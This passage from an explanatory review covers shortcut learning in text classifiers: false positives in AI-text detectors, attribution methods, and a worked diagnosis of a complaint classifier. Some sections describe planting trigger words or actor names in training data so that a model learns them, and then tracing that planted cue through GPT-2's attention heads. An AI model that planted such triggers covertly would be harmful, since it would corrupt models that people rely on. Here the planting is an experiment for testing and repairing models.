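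In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 features, such as vocabulary size and readability. The best F1 scores were 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, but the most influential features differed markedly between the two. Much of the human text in the first benchmark was fiction, while the second drew on sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so the classifiers may have partly learned what kind of human writing each benchmark contained.

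### Why a false-positive rate doesn't transfer

A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is simply a score that 1% of some particular group of human texts exceed. Suppose human scores are normally distributed, and a second group's average is higher by Δ standard deviations. Its false-positive rate is then

$$f = 1 - \Phi(2.33 - \Delta)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of one standard deviation raises the rate from 1% to 9%, and a difference of two raises it to 37%. According to Pudasaini and colleagues, the company Turnitin reports that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of documents. An average like this can be correct even if the rate is many times higher for one group of writers.

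Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how false positive rates differ between sources. They set a threshold for 50-token passages that should have flagged 5% of human texts from three sources combined. At that threshold, a detector based on average token probability flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of human-written news passages.

Passage length also affects the false-positive rate, because a score averaged over fewer tokens varies more. If the average human score stays the same, a threshold that flags 1% of human passages would flag 12.2% of those a quarter as long. In practice, the average may also shift. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages, while the detector based on average token probability flagged 1.0%.

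### Recalibration, minimum length and abstention

Janga and Zhan corrected for length by comparing each new passage with human passages of the same length. If 19 of 999 human passages score at least as high as a new passage, its p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 2%, and a detector with a 5% limit flags it. This kept the average false-positive rate at about 5% for every detector and length. The method needs many human passages, though. With 100 comparison passages, the actual rate was usually between 2% and 10%, and with 1,000 it was between about 4% and 6%.

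The correction doesn't fix differences between sources, because the 5% applies only to the mix of texts used for comparison. A detector can measure a text's length, but it usually has no information about the writer's first language or education.

Recalibration also can't separate texts that have the same scores. If t is recall and δ is the largest difference between the shares of AI texts and formal human texts that any rule using the score could flag, then

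$$f \ge t - \delta$$

With δ at 0.3, catching 90% of AI texts means wrongly flagging at least 60% of formal human-written texts. When the AI text came from familiar sources, Smirnov could raise the ELECTRA detector's threshold to cut false positives on formal essays from 40% to 5.5% while still catching 90% of AI texts. To catch 90% of text from new AI models, the detector had to flag 68% of the formal essays. Adding labelled formal essays to the training data reduced that share to 42%, while adding only essays by non-native writers raised it to 72%.

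Requiring a minimum text length helps when short texts give a detector too little evidence. At 200 tokens, the longest passages that Janga and Zhan tested, Binoculars detected 59% of AI texts and the detector based on average token probability detected 36%. They estimate that the token-probability detector would need about 1,100 tokens to detect 80%, but this assumes that average scores don't change with length, and in their own data they did.

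They also tested a rule that makes a detector abstain from giving a verdict at text lengths where its recall is too low. When they required 80% recall, every detector abstained at every length, and when they lowered the requirement to 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. The rule prevents accusations based on a few words, but it depends only on length, so it doesn't make the remaining verdicts equally reliable for all writers.

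### Is predictability a shortcut?

Whether a text is AI-written depends on who or what produced it, not on its wording, so predictability fits the definition of a shortcut. An editor can make an essay more predictable without changing its author. By that standard, however, any detector that sees only the text relies on a shortcut. It is more useful to distinguish between cues that come from how models generate text and cues that come from how people assemble datasets.

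How strongly predictable wording suggests that AI wrote a text depends on the writer. Suppose 40% of AI texts are at least as predictable as a certain essay. If only 1% of informal human texts are that predictable, such predictability is 40 times as common in AI texts, which makes it strong evidence of AI writing. If 40% of formal student essays are that predictable, it is no evidence against a student who writes formally. A detector takes a shortcut when it treats predictability as equally strong evidence in both cases.

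Some detectors partly correct for this by comparing a text's predictability with a model-based estimate of how predictable that passage should be. In Smirnov's tests, two of these detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, did not rank formal human writing as more AI-like than informal writing. But Binoculars caught only 15.9% of text from new AI models, compared with 96.6% for a supervised classifier at the same false-positive rate.

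Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that as long as some students write like AI models, a detector that judges a single text must either miss some AI-written work or accuse some of those students. Better engineering can't remove this trade-off, according to Garland, who recommends redesigning assessments so that a decision doesn't depend on one submitted document.

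## Finding an unsuspected shortcut and ruling out other causes

A probe set can test for a cue only after someone has guessed what the cue is. Some of the earlier tests need less of a guess. A hypothesis-only baseline shows that the label can be predicted from one sentence alone, the z-test for artefacts identifies single words, and leave-one-dataset-out testing shows that a classifier depends on where its data came from. Developers can find more candidate cues by searching the trained classifier, the training data or both.

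### Words that matter in only one collection

Attribution methods, such as SHAP, score each word in a text by its influence on the classifier's output. A high score doesn't show whether the word is a cue or genuine evidence, because "Spielberg" and "terrible" can both have a strong influence. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing collections of text. Their method has three steps:

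1. Rank words by how much attention BERT pays to them when it classifies a text, averaged over a whole collection.
2. Repeat this on a second collection for the same task, and keep the words that rank much higher in the first. "Terrible" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
3. Replace each remaining word with close alternatives, and keep the words whose replacement changes the classifier's accuracy most. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" changed the answer from negative to positive.

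Crowd workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table shows how many of the top 50 words they judged to be shortcuts.

| Collection | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Step 2 also keeps genuine words that are specific to one subject, such as "delicious", and step 3 removes only some of them. Step 2 discards any cue that both collections share, but Ravuru and Srivastava object that shared cues are common when the annotators of both collections followed similar instructions.

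A word on the final list may also do little harm. Many of the words listed for kitchen reviews were brand names such as Pyrex, and the classifier correctly classified 99.15% of the kitchen test reviews that contained listed words. Masking those words during training raised its accuracy on SST-2 only from 71.5% to 72.8%.

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, criticise the method for not measuring this harm and for assuming that a genuine word can't act as a shortcut. A classifier that relies on "good", for instance, may misread "not good". Their own method masks the least influential words of a text one by one until the classifier's answer changes. The words still unmasked just before the change become a candidate pattern, which the researchers check on data from another source.

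For a RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI, one such pattern was "soon" in the hypothesis, which nobody had reported before. On a harder inference collection, the classifier predicted "neutral" for 64% of the pairs with this pattern, and its F1 score was 6.5 points lower on them than on the whole collection. Those pairs might be harder for some other reason, so the lower score alone doesn't establish that "soon" caused the errors.

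### Attribution methods disagree

These searches depend on attribution scores, which each method calculates differently. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested the main methods by planting cues, so they knew which words a good method should find. In one experiment, they added two nonsense words to some film reviews and set the label according to which came first. On a test set with the planted words, BERT trained on the altered data was 100% accurate, while BERT trained on the original reviews did no better than chance. The first model must therefore have relied on the planted words.

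The researchers measured the share of the two planted words that each method ranked in its top two. The table gives this share for BERT, as reported in Filippova and Ebert's (2022) blog post of the same title, and for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in sequence.

| Method | How it scores a word | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | size of the output's slope with respect to the word's vector | 100% | 51% |
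| LIME | effect of masking random sets of words | 78% | 85% |
| Integrated Gradients | slopes averaged on a path from a blank text to the real one | 71% | 71% |
| Gradient × Input | slope multiplied by the word's vector | 31% | 92% |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Changing one setting also had a large effect. For BERT, Integrated Gradients fell from 71% to 14% when padding tokens, instead of mask tokens, represented the blank text. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large.

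Before trusting an attribution method, a developer can repeat this test by planting a cue in a copy of the training data. Success shows only that the method can find cues of that kind. Word scores are poor at revealing cues such as word overlap because they don't show how the highlighted words relate to each other.

### Attention heads that settle the label early

Another approach is to find the parts of a model that carry the cue to the output. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 on excerpts from film reviews. They put one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering about 0.3% of the training set. Putting the name from the positive reviews into every test review raised recall for positive reviews from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 30% to 67%. With equal numbers of positive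 and negative reviews, precision fell from 74% to 59%.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the model on a review with the planted name and on a copy with a random name. They then replaced one part's activations in the first run with those from the second and measured how much the output changed. The largest effect came from a few attention heads in late layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and these copied evidence for a label from the actor's name to the position where the model gives its answer.

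GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at the name can't depend on anything the reviewer writes after it. The heads were therefore using evidence about the label that was available before the end of the review.

The researchers turned this finding into an attribution method. For each influential head h, they multiply its attention to word i, A, by the difference D that the word's activations would make between the two labels' logits, then add up the results:

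$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_h A_h(i)\,D_h(i)$$

If a head gives a name an attention of 0.4 and D is 5, that head adds 2 to the name's score. These scores separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME's did, with a wider gap between the two groups of names. They also required one run of the model per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

Switching off the heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point.

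The experiments covered only names, in one type of model. The method also gives high scores to words that are genuine evidence, such as "good", so someone still has to decide which words are surface cues. When a model uses the whole sentence, the evidence may collect at the final full stop, which the method would then highlight.

### Grammars fitted to a dataset

A search for single words can't find a cue that consists of a relation between two sentences. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched for such patterns by fitting a grammar to each dataset without using the labels. For sentence pairs, the grammar generates both sentences from one tree, so "man" in one can line up with "woman" in the other, or an added adjective with nothing. Each piece of a tree becomes a feature Z that is present or absent, and the researchers rank these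 features by their mutual information with the label Y:

$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\log\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero if the feature and the label are independent. In film reviews, the search found ratings such as "4 / 10" and mentions of length such as "30 minutes", which appeared mostly in negative reviews. The next table shows some patterns in sentence pairs. For each pattern, it gives BERT's accuracy on test pairs that had the pattern's usual label and on counterexamples.

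| Pattern | Usual label | Share of training pairs with that label | BERT, usual label | BERT, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite subjects ("man" / "woman") | contradiction | 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Opposite verbs ("standing" / "sitting") | contradiction | 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Added adjective ("tall") | neutral | 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Same popular topic in both Quora questions | duplicate | 82.9% | 98.4% | 56.9% |

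The last row shows a source of false positives that the word-scrambling tests wouldn't reveal. When both questions were about a topic such as Donald Trump or New Year's resolutions, BERT wrongly labeled 43% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

Counterexamples may be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also edited sentences to add opposite adjectives that described different things, as in black dogs playing with a white ball. In 71% of these cases, BERT wrongly answered "contradiction" for at least one edited version.

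The grammar's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Doubling the length of both sentences multiplies the computation by 64, so the researchers left out the longest pairs, about 20% of SNLI and 30% of the Quora data. A single tree also fits badly when the two sentences have very different structures.

### UNMASK, step by step

UNMASK, a method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches the data for cues and tests the classifier. They applied it mainly to MNLI and CivilComments, searching 5,000 training examples from each.

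First, GPT-4o receives small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test of whether two sentences share more than half the words of the shorter one. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o corrects it if not. The program also merges nearly identical patterns.

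Next, the program tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it, and the association must be statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another. The program then keeps the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

The last step tests the classifier. After a quick screen on counterexamples that contain the pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava count the classifier as relying on a pattern if removing the pattern lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

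| Patterns remaining | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested by GPT-4o | 625 | 1,695 |
| After removing duplicates | 395 | 506 |
| After checking the code | 301 | 418 |
| After merging patterns that match the same texts | 172 | 223 |
| Selected by the statistics | 10 | 10 |
| BERT relies on them | 9 | 10 |
| RoBERTa relies on them | 6 | 10 |

In MNLI, the search found word overlap and negation again, and removing overlap lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. Six of the ten CivilComments patterns contained names of groups, although GPT-4o had no list of groups to look for. Together, these six patterns covered all of the dataset's eight labelled identities except "male" and "female".

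A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label. The method can't find cues, such as a writing style, that can't be expressed as a true-or-false line of code. Rewriting can also change more than the pattern, and GPT-4o often removed several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

### Did finding the cues help?

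The same lines of code can sort training examples into groups by cue and label, so people don't have to label the groups. Using these groups to retrain BERT's last layer raised its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. A search for single words found only insults and led to a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%.

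However, the result depended on the repair method. With a method that gives less weight to examples a cue-only model can already label, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% using UNMASK's patterns and 69.3% using the single-word search. UNMASK's patterns reduced false positives on harmless comments about every group, but the classifier missed more toxic ones.

On HANS, the best repair raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. The gain looks large partly because this BERT model started lower than the unrepaired versions in the earlier experiments. Results also varied by several points between training runs.

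### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

Researchers can measure a correlation from the dataset alone, but they have to test each trained classifier separately to find out whether it relies on that correlation. The three patterns that only BERT relied on all involved negation or words such as "always", and removing these patterns barely affected RoBERTa.

Ravuru and Srivastava also cite a pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten, yet it did not pass the test for reliance in either model. This is weaker evidence because the test had only 27 examples. The average drop was 7.4 points, about as large as for some patterns that passed.

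In film reviews, none of the 13 testable patterns had a clear effect on BERT, although words such as "excellent" predict the label well. BERT may still use "excellent" in the original reviews. The rewritten reviews had to express the same opinion, so BERT could use whatever words now expressed it.

### Diagnosing a fall in precision

Suppose the kettle company's complaint classifier suddenly produces many more false alarms. All the counts below are invented.

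| | Original test | New month |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,000 | 500 |
| Other messages | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Complaints flagged | 900 | 450 |
| Other messages flagged | 180 | 950 |
| Precision | 83.3% | 32.1% |

Recall is 90% in both columns, but the false-positive rate has risen from 2% to 10%. With the old error rates, precision at the new month's 5% base rate would have been 70.3%, so the lower share of complaints explains only part of the fall in precision.

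Sweeping the threshold tests whether every message now scores a little higher. If so, raising the threshold would restore the old error rates. The company raises it until the false-positive rate is back to 2%, but recall falls to 55%, which means some messages labelled "other" now score higher than many complaints. A shortcut could cause this, but so could wrong labels.

**Staff relabel a sample of the false positives.** They mix 190 of the 950 with other messages and label them without seeing the old labels or the classifier's scores. Of the 190 sampled, they judge 38 to be complaints. Annotators had counted 28 of these as enquiries because they were following new instructions for messages about late parcels, and the other 10 are ordinary labelling mistakes. After relabelling the rest, staff find 190 complaints among all 950, which leaves 760 real false positives and raises precision to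 45.7%. The false-positive rate is still 8.2%, about four times the old rate.

The company looks for common words in one half of the false positives and checks them on the other half, so that a chance pattern is less likely to mislead it. One candidate cue is a line beginning "Order number:", which a new contact form adds. In the training data, this line came mostly from a complaints form. The company then compares negatives with and without the line.

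| Harmless messages | Total | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an order-number line | 1,900 | 608 | 32.0% |
| Without one | 7,410 | 152 | 2.1% |

People who give an order number may write about different subjects than people who don't, so the company repeats the comparison for delivery questions alone. It finds rates of 30% and 3%, which means the subject can't explain most of the difference.

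**Removing the cue from flagged negatives.** The company deletes the order-number line from 200 of the 608 flagged messages, and 150 are no longer flagged. As a control, it deletes a different line of similar length from the original versions of the same 200 messages, and only 12 lose their flag. The order-number line therefore seems to account for about 69% of the 608 false positives, or roughly 420 of the 760 in total. Deleting a line is easy, but when a cue is part of a sentence, someone has to rewrite the sentence and check that the correct label hasn't changed.

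### Telling a shortcut from other causes

Several causes can operate at once, as they do in this example. Each tends to leave different evidence:

| Cause | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Lower base rate | Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same |
| General shift in scores | A new threshold restores both rates |
| Noisy labels | Relabelling turns many false positives into true ones, with no common theme |
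| Changed label definition | The relabelled messages are of one kind, and old examples of that kind get a different label under the new instructions |
| Plain difficulty | People disagree about the flagged messages too, and removing any one cue has little effect |
| Shortcut | People agree that the messages are harmless, false positives are concentrated where the cue occurs, and removing it clears many of them |

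A classifier can also do worse on new data because the two datasets define a label differently. Haraguchi and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on tweets and tested it on Amazon reviews, where it did worse on texts containing words such as "worst" and "poor". They noticed that many reviews labelled neutral contained both praise and criticism, and concluded that the classifier used one opinion and ignored the other. But if "neutral" meant mostly "no opinion" in the tweets and "mixed opinions" in the reviews, even a careful reader who had learned the first meaning would make some of the same errors. Relabelling a sample from both datasets under one set of instructions would show how many errors remain.

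Some messages may be flagged because they are hard to classify, so the company should check for this separately. After it deleted the order-number line from 200 messages, 50 were still flagged. Suppose three staff members label these 50 independently and disagree about 30, such as one in which a customer asks for the third time where a parcel is. Those 30 are borderline cases, but the other 20 are clearly harmless, so the company should search them for a second cue.
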